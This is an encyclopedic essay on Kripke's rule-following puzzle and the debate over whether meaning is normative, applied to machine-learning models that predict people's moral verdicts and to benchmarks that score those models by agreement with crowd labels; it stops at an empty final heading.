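# The Normativity of Meaning and Learning Moral Concepts from Human Judgments

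## Words, correct use and judgment data

Philosophers of language who debate the normativity of meaning ask whether someone who means green by "green" therefore ought to use the word in some ways and not in others. The current debate goes back to Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings an argument that no fact about a speaker determines how the speaker's words correctly apply, not even all the facts about what the speaker would say when asked.

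A related problem has come up in machine learning, where researchers train models on large collections of people's moral judgments. Such a collection shows which acts people called wrong or unfair, but not whether they were right to, and it leaves some doubt about what they meant.

### What people say and what is correct

The English word "green" and the French word "vert" express the same concept, a way of thinking about things that a person can use in either language or in silence. The extension of "green" is the set of things to which the word correctly applies. It includes leaves in forests that nobody has ever entered, but not a blue jacket that somebody once called green by mistake.

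A correctness condition is what must hold of a thing for a word or concept to apply to it truly. For example, "green" applies correctly to an object if and only if the object is green. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) treats the idea that meaningful words have such conditions as hardly open to challenge. Philosophers argue over whether correctness is truth or something closer to justified assertion, but a word with no correctness condition would not mean anything. To apply "green", in the sense used here, is to assert that some object is green, so a person who only asks "is it green?" has neither applied nor misapplied the word.

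A disposition is a fact about what someone or something would do in given circumstances. A glass has a disposition to shatter when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. A speaker's dispositions to use "green" include what she would say if shown one jacket in daylight or another under a street lamp, though most such situations never arise.

Suppose Anna sees a blue jacket under a yellow lamp and says "green". A psychologist could record her answer and predict what she would say about the next jacket without knowing the jacket's real color. Whether her answer is correct depends on the jacket, which is blue, so Anna is wrong. What she ought to say is less clear and may depend on her situation. If a court has asked for her honest impression, perhaps she ought to say "green". If a violent man is looking for the jacket's owner, perhaps she ought to say whatever sends him the wrong way. Those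 obligations come from honesty and from concern for the owner. Philosophers disagree about whether there is also a semantic ought, an obligation that would come from the meaning of "green" alone and that Anna would break just by calling a blue thing green. Normativists hold that meaning essentially involves oughts of some such kind. Anti-normativists reply that Anna has said something false, but that meaning alone puts her under no obligation.

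### Addition and quaddition

Kripke's best-known example is about arithmetic. Imagine a person who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. (The figure is absurdly low, but everyone has some limit of this kind, because nobody has done more than finitely many sums.) Someone now asks for 68 + 57. The person works it out and answers 125. A skeptic objects that the answer should have been 5, because in the past the person used "+" for a different function, quaddition, which Kripke defined as follows:

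x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Every sum the person has ever done fits this definition. For example, three and four make seven under both addition and quaddition. If "+" stood for quaddition all along, and the person wants to keep using the sign as before, they should answer 5.

Nobody believes this suggestion, and Kripke himself called it wild. But if it is false, something must make it false, and the skeptic asks what that is. The person's past answers can't make it false, since they fit both functions. Recalling an instruction such as "count out two heaps, push them together and count the result" doesn't obviously help either, because the person has only ever applied "count" to smallish heaps, and the skeptic can reinterpret that word in the same way. Kripke considered and rejected many other candidates, including a distinctive inner experience,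 a mental picture and the greater simplicity of addition. He also rejected dispositions, arguing that they don't cover very large numbers, that they include dispositions to make mistakes, and that they concern what a person will say rather than what would be right.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* separates two senses in which 125 is the correct answer. In the arithmetical sense, 125 is the sum of 68 and 57 regardless of what anyone means by "+" or any other symbol, and the skeptic accepts this. In the metalinguistic sense, 125 is the correct answer to the written question "68 + 57 = ?" only if "+" stands for addition, and the skeptic asks for evidence that it does.

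Kripke's skeptic is asking what fixes the meaning of "+", not how the person can be sure of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), he grants the person a perfect memory of every past use of the sign and access to every fact about their own mind and behavior that might be relevant. An ordinary skeptic about knowledge allows that there may be a fact but denies that anyone can know it. Kripke's skeptic argues that if the person still cannot point to the fact that makes "+" mean addition, there is no such fact. This is the usual reading of the challenge, but Hannah Ginsborg has defended the view that it is about knowledge.

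Arithmetic is only the tidiest case of the problem, which applies to all linguistic expressions, as Verheggen puts it in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*. The standard rival meaning for "green" is "grue", which is true of things that are green before some chosen date and blue afterwards. Until that date, a person who means green and a person who means grue call the same things "green". Whatever fixes the word's meaning has to pick out the green things rather than the grue ones. Most philosophers accept that requirement, whether or not they think meaning is normative.

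### Models that predict verdicts

A verdict predictor is a model trained to predict people's moral judgments about described cases. To build one, researchers gather short descriptions of acts, pay people to judge them, and fit a model to the results. They leave some of the judged cases out of training and score the model by how often its answers on those cases match the people's.

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced ETHICS, one of the most widely used collections of moral judgments, in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. It has more than 130,000 examples. For the part on everyday morality, the researchers asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to write one scenario of a sentence or two in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not. Other workers then relabeled the scenarios, and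 the researchers discarded those that drew too much disagreement. They also avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing. ETHICS counts "I broke into a building" as wrong, although a firefighter might have good reason to do it. The researchers set aside 3,885 everyday-morality cases for testing and another 3,964 for a harder test.

The fitting step is simple to write down. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, describe the data as pairs, each made up of a situation s and a judgment j that a person gave about it. Training adjusts the model so that the recorded judgments become as probable as possible, which means making this sum as large as possible:

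log p(j₁ | s₁) + log p(j₂ | s₂) + … + log p(j_N | s_N)

Here p(j | s) is the probability that the model assigns to judgment j for situation s. The sum drops sharply whenever the model gave a low probability to what a person said. It contains no term for whether the person was right. Talat and colleagues concluded that we should expect a model that does well on this measure to give about the same spread of answers as a poll of the people who supplied the data, and no more. They were criticizing a system called Delphi. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) later reported that Delphi's answers matched crowdworkers' labels on 92.8 percent of held-out cases.

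*Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) collected judgments on 300 scenarios from 101 participants, who answered "blame", "neutral" or "support". In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking toward his barn late at night. About 59 percent of the answers were "support", 24 percent "neutral" and 18 percent "blame". The researchers scored their model by the share of scenarios on which its most probable answer matched the majority's. A model that answered "blame" for the farmer would therefore be marked incorrect, even if shooting the stranger is in fact wrong.

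Researchers normally score models this way, including many models not built for the purpose. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. All but one asked the models for verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference standard, such as crowd labels or expert opinions. Many of these researchers are careful about what they claim for the standard. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, call the majority label a practical point of comparison, not moral truth, and Jiang and colleagues released their judgments without endorsing them as correct.

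How much this caution matters depends on the kind of mistake in the labels. Independent errors, such as misreading "returned the wallet" as "retained the wallet" or pressing the wrong button, vary from worker to worker and tend to cancel when researchers pool several judgments of the same case. Shared errors, which most workers make on the same kind of case, remain after pooling. Discarding cases with low agreement doesn't remove them either. If nearly all the workers undervalue the same sort of victim, they will agree with one another, and the case will seem especially clear. The same pool of workers labels the held-out cases, so the test contains the same error, and a model that has learned the error scores better.

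*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning* (2026) connects this situation with Kripke's puzzle about meaning. His own solution appeals to the speaker's community, whose members keep correcting one another. Other people will correct a child who answers 5, but a model under test is only compared against a benchmark, which the paper describes as "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". That record does not change if the community later decides that some of those judgments were mistaken.

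### The town that calls things "unfair"

Imagine a town whose people often call acts "unfair". They say it of a shopkeeper who overcharges a neighbor, and of a foreman who takes credit for another man's work. But they are more lenient when the victim comes from elsewhere. If the shopkeeper overcharges a traveler by the same amount, they say it isn't unfair. Nearly everyone in the town reliably judges this way.

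Their verdicts fit two hypotheses. They may mean by "unfair" what most English speakers mean and share an error about outsiders, or their word may express a narrower concept, unfair-to-insiders, in which case they are making no error.

| Case | The town's verdict | If the word means unfair | If the word means unfair-to-insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper overcharges a neighbor | "unfair" | correct | correct |
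| Shopkeeper overcharges a traveler | "not unfair" | mistaken | correct |
| Shopkeeper charges both the marked price | "not unfair" | correct | correct |

(The table takes for granted that overcharging a traveler really is unfair. Without that there would be no mistake to discuss.)

The narrower reading is less far-fetched than quaddition, because ordinary languages contain words that work this way. For example, a man who is rude to a stranger two hundred miles from home has not been unneighborly, and people who don't call him that are not overlooking anything. The townspeople's "unfair" could be a word of this kind, or it could mean the same as ours and they could have a blind spot in applying it.

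The town poses a harder problem than the sum in one respect. Addition and quaddition give the same answer in every past case but different answers to 68 + 57, so the person's answer is at least new evidence, even if the skeptic has a reply to it. The two hypotheses about the town differ on whether the recorded verdicts were correct, but they predict the same verdicts about future travelers, so collecting more verdicts would not distinguish them. If anything does, it must be some other fact about the town, such as how the townspeople respond when a traveler complains that they would never put up with the same treatment themselves. Kripke's skeptic would expect no such fact to distinguish them either, and would conclude that neither hypothesis is true.

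Suppose researchers train a verdict predictor on the town's judgments, and it matches the townspeople on every held-out case. Like them, it gives the verdict "not unfair" about the traveler. It may have acquired the concept unfair along with the town's mistakes about outsiders, or it may have acquired the concept unfair-to-insiders, in which case it has no mistakes to correct. The difference matters in practice to someone who wants to use the model to spot unfair treatment of travelers.

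One remedy is to train on the verdicts a judge with idealized competence would give, with every source of error removed, but it is difficult to identify those sources without first deciding which of the town's verdicts are mistakes. If the word means unfair, indifference to outsiders is a source of error, but if it means unfair-to-insiders, that indifference is part of using the word correctly, and a judge without it would get some cases wrong.

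## Kripke's argument that dispositions do not settle what is correct

The person in Kripke's example, here called Ruth, has only done sums that fit both addition and quaddition, but she is also disposed to give particular answers to sums she hasn't done. Before anyone asked her for 68 + 57, she was disposed to answer 125, while someone who meant quaddition would have been disposed to answer 5. A natural reply to the skeptic is therefore that Ruth meant addition because she would have given the sum if asked.

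Dispositionalism turns this reply into a theory. It holds that a person's dispositions to use a word, described without mentioning meaning, fix what she means by it. In the simple version that Kripke discussed, Ruth means addition by "+" if and only if, for any two numbers m and n, she is disposed to answer "m + n = ?" with their sum. The theory would be uninformative if it described her dispositions in terms of meaning. Ruth is no doubt disposed to give whatever answer fits what she means, when nothing goes wrong, but knowing this doesn't help us find out what she means.

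Kripke discussed the dispositional view at greater length than any other candidate account of meaning and raised three objections to it, about finitude, error and normativity. He presented them as Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, he endorsed neither the argument nor its accompanying solution. Readers often treat the three objections as one, and Kripke encouraged this by writing that almost all the objections "boil down to" the one about normativity. But they rest on different premises, so a philosopher can accept one and reject the others.

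### Finitude

The first objection runs as follows:

1. If Ruth means addition by "+", then "m + n = ?" has one correct answer for every pair of numbers, however large.
2. Ruth is disposed to give answers only up to some size. With bigger numbers she would lose track or shrug, and with the biggest she would die before the questioner finished reading them out.
3. Some other function agrees with addition for every pair within her reach and differs from it beyond.
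4. Her dispositions therefore fit both functions, and cannot make it the case that she means addition.

Premise 3 needs only a new definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the new function skaddition:

x * y = x + y, if x and y are small enough for Ruth to have any disposition to add them

x * y = 5, otherwise

Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, calls the numbers beyond the limit inaccessible. Compact notation such as exponents lets Ruth write some enormous numbers briefly, but there is still a largest number she can handle. She also had to learn exponents through a definition whose words already meant something.

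The objection also applies beyond arithmetic. Boghossian argues that even if the universe contains finitely many dogs, "dog" applies to every possible dog and to nothing else, and a theory of meaning has to explain this. Similarly, "unfair" applies or fails to apply to acts that nobody will ever perform, and to disputes whose files would take a person two hundred years to read.

Simon Blackburn answered in 1984 that even ordinary objects have dispositions covering infinitely many cases. There are infinitely many places and angles at which a blow would break a fragile glass. It would break if struck on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before anyone got it there. Perhaps Ruth has a similar disposition, so that the answer she would accept for two inaccessible numbers is the one she would reach by repeating her existing procedures often enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy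 objects to the word "procedures", because using a procedure means following a rule, and which rule Ruth follows is the point at issue. Blackburn can say that the answers within her reach conform to addition, but they also conform to skaddition.

Boghossian's 2015 reply challenges the comparison between Ruth and the glass. He grants that a finite thing can have a disposition covering infinitely many cases, but questions whether Ruth has this one. The glass would have the same structure on Alpha Centauri, whereas Ruth would have to be changed before she could answer questions about inaccessible numbers. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's illustration, she would need a brain the size of the universe. She would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with that brain, but this does not show that she has the potential to become world champion. Boghossian's own example is a Volkswagen Golf, which would overtake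 a Bentley if it had a Ferrari's engine, but nobody would say that the Golf is therefore disposed to overtake Bentleys.

Boghossian had once been less impressed by the objection. In *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989), he pointed out that science idealizes all the time. Nobody knows everything that would be true if gases met the conditions of the ideal gas laws, but physicists know that their volume would vary inversely with pressure. He concluded that Kripke had to do more than complain that we have no idea what Ruth would do with extra brain matter. Boghossian accepted that some idealizations are illegitimate (a tortoise cannot outrun a hare just because a bigger, faster tortoise could), but he left it to Kripke to show that the idealization about Ruth was one of them. By 2015 he thought he could show this himself, because the dispositions that explain what Ruth means now must be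 ones she has with her present powers.

The distinction between changing a thing's circumstances and changing the thing itself is less clear than it seems in the car example. The ideal gas laws also describe altered objects, since real molecules take up space and attract one another. But Kripke had noticed a further difficulty for Blackburn. There are many ways to enlarge a brain, and while some would leave Ruth giving sums, others might drive her mad or leave her answering 5. If we describe the enlargement in purely physical terms, we cannot tell which result we would get. We could instead stipulate an enlargement that lets her carry out her intentions about "+", and she would then give the right answers, but this assumes that her intentions were about addition.

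A dispositionalist might give up the claim that meaning addition is the same thing as having certain dispositions, and say only that two people with exactly the same dispositions must mean the same thing. Philosophers call this weaker relation supervenience. Boghossian thinks the finitude objection refutes even this weaker claim, provided that meaning is determinate at all, because a person's dispositions don't extend to the cases where addition and skaddition differ. But the objection gives no reason to doubt that Ruth's dispositions settle the answers to sums within her reach, such as 68 + 57, or that a crowdworker's dispositions settle what "wrong" applies to in a case described in two sentences.

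### Error

The second objection does apply to short cases:

1. Someone who means addition can be reliably disposed to give certain wrong answers.
2. If dispositions fix meaning in the simple way, she means whichever function her answers fit.
3. The simple view therefore implies that she means some other function and that her answers are correct.
4. But she means addition, and the answers are mistakes.

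Suppose a man forgets to carry when he adds 19 and 19. He adds nine and nine to get 18, writes down the 8, then adds the two remaining ones and arrives at 28. Addition without carrying is also a mathematical function, and it gives 28 here. On the simple view, that is the function he means, and 28 is the right answer.

Kripke's man forgets to carry only "in certain circumstances" and otherwise adds as we do. If he never carried, we might be tempted to agree that he meant something else by "+". In Boghossian's version, a man who means horse by "horse" will also say "horse" when he sees a sufficiently horsey-looking cow on a dark night. If the word applies to everything he is disposed to call "horse", then it means horse or cow, and he was right to call the cow "horse".

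Dispositionalism in this form would also settle the case of the town too quickly. The townspeople are disposed to say "not unfair" when a shopkeeper overcharges a traveler, so on this view they mean unfair-to-insiders by "unfair" and have made no mistake. That may be true of them, but the theory implies the same about any town with a blind spot, so it provides no evidence about this one.

One way to repair the dispositional account is to count only some of a person's dispositions, such as those she has when sober and well rested. Kripke replied that the man in his example might forget to carry precisely when he is well rested and in pleasant surroundings. Many philosophers have tried to specify conditions that avoid this problem without mentioning meaning, and anyone who wants to define a competent moral judge faces the same task.

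Taken alone, the error objection shows that the whole set of a person's dispositions does not fix what she means, though some selected part of the set might. The objection also needs no premise about what people ought to say. As Boghossian writes in a footnote to the 2015 paper, to make a mistake a person need only apply a word to something outside its extension. An anti-normativist can therefore use the objection too.

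### Normativity

The third objection is the one Kripke thought most basic:

1. If Ruth means addition by "+", she should answer 125.
2. Her being disposed to answer 125 implies at most that she will.
3. A fact that implies only what she will do cannot be the same fact as one that implies what she should do.
4. Meaning addition is therefore not a matter of being disposed to give sums.

Kripke wrote, "The relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive." He also made the point in terms of justification. Ruth is confident that the answer is 125 because she thinks it follows from what she has always meant, but a tendency to say "125" does not by itself show that she is justified in saying it.

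If this objection succeeded, it would apply even to a speaker who is immune to the objections from finitude and error. Imagine a woman who never miscalculates, never dies, and can take in numbers of any size. Her dispositions match addition perfectly, but Kripke would still say that her meaning addition does not consist in them.

The first premise is the one that normativists and anti-normativists dispute, and Kripke's own wording of it is milder than many readers have supposed. He wrote that if I intend to accord with my past meaning, I should answer 125. According to notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia, he said at a 2021 seminar in New York that he had only this conditional "should" in mind. That makes the premise easier to accept, but it weakens the step to the conclusion, because descriptive facts often support conditional "shoulds". For example, if a train leaves at nine, someone who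 intends to catch it should be at the station by nine, but the departure time is still an ordinary fact.

Boghossian argues instead that even if the concept of meaning is normative, it follows only that this concept differs from the concept of a disposition. A utilitarian can say that an act's goodness consists in its promoting happiness while admitting that "good" and "promotes happiness" express different concepts. A dispositionalist can likewise say that meaning something consists in having certain dispositions while admitting that the concepts differ.

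He thinks an argument about explanation survives, one that does not depend on any claim about what a speaker ought to say. Suppose Ruth looks at 68 + 57 and is disposed to say "125", but keeps quiet. Her meaning addition helps to explain that disposition. Nothing explains itself, so her meaning addition cannot be the disposition it explains. A dispositionalist might reply that meaning addition is a standing disposition to give sums, which explains the momentary disposition to say "125", much as a man's bad temper explains why he is ready to shout this morning.

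Some of the confusion between the objections comes from different uses of the word "normativity". In 1989 Boghossian used it as "simply a new name for the familiar fact" that meaningful words have conditions of correct use, and he discussed the cow on the dark night under that heading. The error objection is a normativity objection in this sense, but not if normativity requires a semantic ought.

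### Machines

A calculator is a finite physical thing, and it seems to compute addition and nothing else. If it does, perhaps Ruth can too, by having something like a calculator in her head.

C. B. Martin and John Heil defended a version of this idea in 1998. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a table of rules and a tape to write on, and the table determines which function it computes however short the tape is. Ruth might likewise have one part that holds the rule for adding and another that limits the size of the numbers she can use it on. The rule would cover every number, even if she never uses it on most of them. Boghossian doubts that a concept like ought would have anything corresponding to these two parts. For addition, he grants the division but asks which rule the first part holds, since that part is a piece of brain that will wear out, and what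 it does before then fits addition and skaddition equally well.

Kripke had made the same point about machines. A program for addition is abstract and yields a sum for every pair of numbers, while a physical machine has finitely many parts and gives finitely many outputs before it breaks down, and along the way its gears slip and its wires melt. Suppose it prints "5" for two large numbers. As Feser (2012) explains in *Kripke contra computationalism*, whether this output is a malfunction depends on which program the machine is running, which is what we were trying to find out. Kripke's answer was that the designer's intention decides. A designer might even have planned to make use of a melting wire, so a machine that is broken for one person may be working perfectly for another.

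Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, defended the ordinary view of machines, and Boghossian retells his simplest example. When three pulses of current go into a plain wire, three come out, so the wire computes the function that returns whatever number it receives. Suppose the wire burns out after 57 pulses. Someone could then say that it was really computing a function that gives different outputs above 57. Stabler answers that the wire would have passed on any number of pulses if it had kept operating normally, and that we know this from simple physics.

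The physics is right, but it does not say what "normally" covers. Boghossian imagines someone who wants a component that conducts for 57 pulses and then stops:

Bent(x) = x, if x is less than 58

Bent(x) = 0, otherwise

For that person, the wire did its job by burning out, and a wire that kept conducting would be defective. Stabler accepted that a claim about what a system computes depends on fixing the conditions of normal operation, and added that the intended conditions are usually obvious. That is reasonable in engineering, but by appealing to intended conditions Stabler concedes most of what Kripke wanted, because it presupposes a person whose intentions already have content.

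Ruth has no designer to determine when her brain is working properly. If a further intention of her own determined this, something would have to fix the content of that intention, and so on without end. Some philosophers appeal to evolution in place of a designer. Natural selection may well have favored brains that count small heaps correctly, but it is hard to see how it could have favored addition over a function that differs from it only for numbers no human brain can take in.

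### A network that nobody programmed

A trained network falls somewhere between the calculator and Ruth. Engineers write the code that runs the network and the code that adjusts its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, but they do not write the function that results from training.

The comparison with a calculator still holds for some faults in a verdict predictor. If a damaged chip changes a digit in one of the weights, the engineers can call the altered output a malfunction, because they have a stored copy of the weights and intended the machine to use it. But they have no plan against which to check the stored copy itself. An engineer can trace a calculator's wrong sum to a gate that departs from the circuit diagram, but a verdict predictor may give a wrong verdict even when its weights are exactly the ones that training produced.

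Suppose two engineers each take a copy of the model trained on the town's judgments, and both copies output "not unfair" for the overcharged traveler. The model is working correctly for the engineer who wants to predict what the townspeople will say, but it is faulty for the one who wants to detect unfair treatment. Because the copies are identical, by Kripke's reasoning nothing in either one makes the output a mistake, and the difference lies in what the engineers want.

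The training objective does not break the tie. Training rewarded the model for matching the recorded judgments, but matching them may not be its purpose. Engineers often choose an objective because they cannot measure what they want, and the second engineer may have had no other way to train a detector of unfairness. Even if we settle the matter by asking the engineers, their answer supplies only what Boghossian calls derived intentionality, a content that the machine has because of what somebody else has in mind. It would make the output wrong for the second engineer's purposes without showing that the model has the concept unfair.

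The finitude objection is, at first, weaker against the network than against Ruth. A model that accepts descriptions up to some maximum length has finitely many possible inputs, and its weights and code determine an output for each, so in principle somebody could list every input with its output. But the objection returns if we ask which concept the outputs express, since "unfair" also applies to cases too long to enter. The error objection is more serious, because even a complete list would not show which outputs are mistakes.

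### Principles that lead from dispositions to meanings

According to *Dispositionalism and Meaning Skepticism* (Pinto 2001), Scott Soames objected in 1997 that the skeptical argument rests on a confusion about how one kind of fact determines another. Kripke may have shown that nobody can work out what Ruth means from her dispositions by reasoning alone. But her dispositions could still determine what she means, just as water is H₂O even though nobody could have worked that out by reasoning alone.

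A dispositionalist who takes this line can propose a principle, such as that anyone who gives sums for all the numbers she can work with means addition, and defend it as she would defend a scientific discovery. The principle is plausible, and it gives the answer we would expect for everybody we know. If asked why it holds, she can say that explanations have to stop somewhere. Boghossian finds this reply in the work of Paul Horwich.

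The skeptic can treat this principle as he treated the plus sign. He can propose "anyone who gives sums within her reach means skaddition" as a rival to "anyone who gives sums within her reach means addition", and no one's behavior will favor the addition version over its rival. If the dispositionalist says that we have always accepted the addition version, the skeptic will ask what we meant by "addition" when we accepted it.

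Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, works through a similar exchange about "green". A woman remembers once thinking that by "green" she did not mean any concept that goes on applying to a thing only if the thing changes color on a certain date. This should rule out grue, unless by "color" she meant schmolor, where a thing that is green before the date and blue after it keeps the same schmolor. She can explain what she meant by "color" only by using more words, which could be reinterpreted in the same way.

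On its own, though, this strategy proves too much, because a skeptic could reinterpret "water is H₂O" in the same way, and nobody would conclude that there is no fact about what water is. Water was H₂O before anyone could say so, and a principle connecting dispositions with meanings might likewise hold whether or not anyone has stated or understood it. To undermine the dispositional account, the skeptic needs an independent reason to doubt that dispositions favor addition.

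Boghossian offers two, the first borrowed from a dispute about vague words. A photographer waves an arm and says, "Stand over there!" It is hard to believe that anything about her psychology determines, to the millimeter, the boundary within which her subject must stand, and a theory that says something does is probably wrong even if it doesn't explain how. He thinks it is just as hard to believe that Ruth's dispositions distinguish addition from its near-duplicates.

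His second reason is that the principle would make it impossible for any human being to mean skaddition by a basic, undefined symbol. Someone who meant skaddition and made no mistakes would answer just as Ruth does, so by the principle she would mean addition. She could avoid this result only by giving answers that are wrong for skaddition, which is absurd. So the dispositionalist needs to explain what makes addition special. David Lewis's explanation is that some properties are more natural than others and so easier to mean. Without such an explanation, a dispositionalist could still accept that no one can mean skaddition by a basic symbol, and say that no one ever has. This position is coherent, but it leaves unexplained why Ruth means what she does.

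### Agreement with a community

Kripke also found what he called a skeptical solution in Wittgenstein. On this solution, no fact about Ruth makes her mean addition, but other people are entitled to say that she does if her answers agree with theirs often enough and her wrong answers look like slips in a procedure they share. Answering 28 to 19 + 19 looks like such a slip, but answering 5 to 68 + 57 does not. Talking this way is useful, since a customer who wants five apples needs to know which grocers count as she does. It also allows Ruth to be wrong, because others can correct her. The main difficulty is that nobody is left to correct the others. Blackburn objected that a community's dispositions are as finite as Ruth's, and that whatever seems right to the whole community will count as right. Boghossian raised the same problem for the stronger view that agreement makes a use correct. If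 one man can take a cow for a horse on a dark night, so can 17,000 people just like him, and on that view they would all be right. The skeptical solution doesn't make this stronger claim, since it describes only when people say that someone means addition, not what makes it true. But it includes no other account of what it would be for everyone to be wrong together. In the town, people would go on saying that their neighbors understood the word "unfair", and they would correct only the person who objected to overcharging travelers.

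## Whether "correct" implies "ought"

Kripke's third objection to dispositionalism starts from the premise that if Ruth means addition by "+", she should answer 125. The best-known argument for premises of this kind comes from Boghossian's 1989 paper and takes two lines:

1. If "green" means green, it applies correctly only to green things.
2. So a speaker who means green by "green" ought to apply it only to green things.

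Everyone in the debate accepts the first line, which gives the word's correctness condition. Normativists think the second line follows from it without any further premise about morality or what the speaker wants. Anti-normativists think it doesn't follow. If it did, philosophers could derive a semantic ought from an uncontroversial premise and use that ought to test any theory of meaning, as Kripke wanted to.

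Boghossian may not have intended the step to be so strong. He wrote that his use of "green" is correct for some things and not for others, but also that he ought to apply a word in certain ways "if I am to apply it in accord with its meaning". The "if" suggests a hypothetical ought, which depends on an aim, like the ought that applies to someone who intends to catch the nine o'clock train. A semantic ought would have to be categorical, binding speakers whatever their aims, because an obligation that depended on those aims would not come from meaning alone.

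### What the ought would require

The most direct way to turn the correctness condition into an obligation is to replace "it is correct to" with "she ought to". The result is "Anna ought to apply 'green' to a thing if and only if it is green." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three readings of this sentence, which differ in how much of it the "ought" governs. In the table, square brackets mark that part, and the jacket in front of Anna is green.

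| Reading | What it states | How Anna can comply |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | If Anna means green by "green", then she ought to [apply "green" to the jacket] if and only if the jacket is green | Call the jacket "green" |
| Intermediate scope | If Anna means green by "green", then she ought to see to it that [she applies "green" to the jacket if and only if the jacket is green] | Call it "green", or dye it blue and not call it "green" |
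| Wide scope | Anna ought to see to it that [if she means green by "green", she applies "green" to the jacket if and only if the jacket is green] | Do either of those, or stop meaning green by "green" |

On the narrow reading, a speaker who means green by a word can meet her semantic obligation only by applying the word to green things. On the wide reading, which philosophers such as Alan Millar favor, she can also meet it by not meaning green by the word.

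Both readings face the problem that there are far too many green things for anyone to label. If Anna ought to apply "green" to a thing whenever it is green, she ought to apply it to every green leaf in every forest, and she can't. Most philosophers accept that ought implies can, meaning that nobody has an obligation she is unable to fulfill. On the wide reading, Anna can comply by ceasing to mean green by "green". But as long as she keeps the word's usual meaning, she breaks the rule for nearly every green thing in the world, and a rule she can obey only by giving up that meaning is hardly a rule for using the word.

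Daniel Whiting proposed in 2007 to drop half of the condition, so that Anna ought to apply "green" to a thing only if it is green. She can manage that by saying nothing. Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi objected in the same year that the weaker principle doesn't forbid anything. They read it like this:

(Anna ought to apply "green" to the jacket) only if the jacket is green.

If the jacket is blue, Anna has no obligation to call it green, but it doesn't follow that she has an obligation not to. Similarly, a man has no obligation to whistle on his way to work, but he does nothing wrong if he whistles. Anna could call the blue jacket green without breaking the rule, so her use of the word would be semantically incorrect but not something she ought to have avoided.

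The objection depends on where the "ought" stands. According to Kaplan (2023), in *The structure of semantic norms*, Hattiangadi later pointed out the ambiguity herself. It disappears if the "ought" governs the whole conditional:

Anna ought to see to it that (she applies "green" to the jacket only if the jacket is green).

If Anna now calls a blue jacket green, she breaks the rule.

Whiting himself took a different route in 2009 and replaced "ought" with "may". Anna may apply "green" to a thing if and only if it is green. This restores both halves of the condition and avoids the trouble about leaves, because a permission can cover more than anyone could ever use. A library card permits its holder to borrow more books than she could read in a lifetime. Whiting, in *What is the Normativity of Meaning?* (2016), treats the permission as equivalent to a prohibition. With "green" in place of his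 example "red", the equivalence works as follows:

1. Anna ought not to apply "green" to x if and only if x is not green.
2. Negating both sides, it is not the case that Anna ought not to apply "green" to x if and only if x is green.
3. To say that it is not the case that she ought not to do something is to say that she may do it. So Anna may apply "green" to x if and only if x is green.

Normativists can therefore state a rule that a speaker can both follow and break. The objections about scope and ability count against particular wordings of normativism. Someone who rejects the view itself needs a reason to think that even the best wording is false, or that if it is true, the obligation comes from something other than meaning.

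### Sorting without prescribing

Hattiangadi argued for this in "Is Meaning Normative?" (2006) and in her book *Oughts and Thoughts* (2007). She accepts that words have correctness conditions, since without them speech would be noise. But she says a rule that states what a word correctly applies to "does not tell me what to do" (quoted in Verheggen 2011, *Semantic Normativity and Naturalism*). The rule divides uses of "green" into correct and incorrect ones. Anna's remark about the blue jacket is incorrect, but that alone doesn't settle whether she should have made it.

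On Hattiangadi's view, it seems that Anna ought to call only green things green because we usually assume that a speaker wants to tell the truth. If Anna doesn't want to, the meaning of "green" alone doesn't oblige her to. In *The Normativity of Meaning*, Liebesman quotes Hattiangadi's remark that a theory of rain would not have to account for the fact that she ought to carry an umbrella. Whether she ought to carry one depends on her wish to stay dry as well as on the rain, and a theory of rain doesn't have to cover her wishes.

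Hattiangadi also thinks that normativism would help the skeptic. G. E. Moore argued that goodness is not a natural property, because however we describe a thing in natural terms, it remains an open question whether it is good. Hattiangadi argues that if meaning were normative, the same reasoning would show that no natural fact could make a word mean anything. Liebesman doubts this. Moore's argument is controversial even in ethics, and a fact can entail normative facts without being normative itself. Hattiangadi's objection to the two-line argument doesn't depend on this further claim.

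A related objection starts from the fact that to apply "green" to a thing is to assert that it is green. Kaplan therefore rewrites the supposed semantic rule as a rule to assert "That's a cat" only of cats, which makes it look like a special case of a general rule against asserting falsehoods. If there is such a general rule, it gives Anna an obligation when combined with the fact that "That's green" means that the thing is green, but that fact may be purely descriptive. Similarly, a law against selling alcohol to children gives a shopkeeper an obligation when combined with a boy's date of birth, but this doesn't make his date of birth normative.

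Whiting doesn't see the link with assertion as a problem. He equates the claim that meaning is normative with the claim that assertion has a norm of truth. He argues that asserting that an object is red requires applying a word that means red, and that applying such a word to an object is asserting that it is red. This shows that the two rules go together, but not that the obligation comes from meaning. The anti-normativist can say that it comes from the practice of telling people things.

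### Two uses of "correct"

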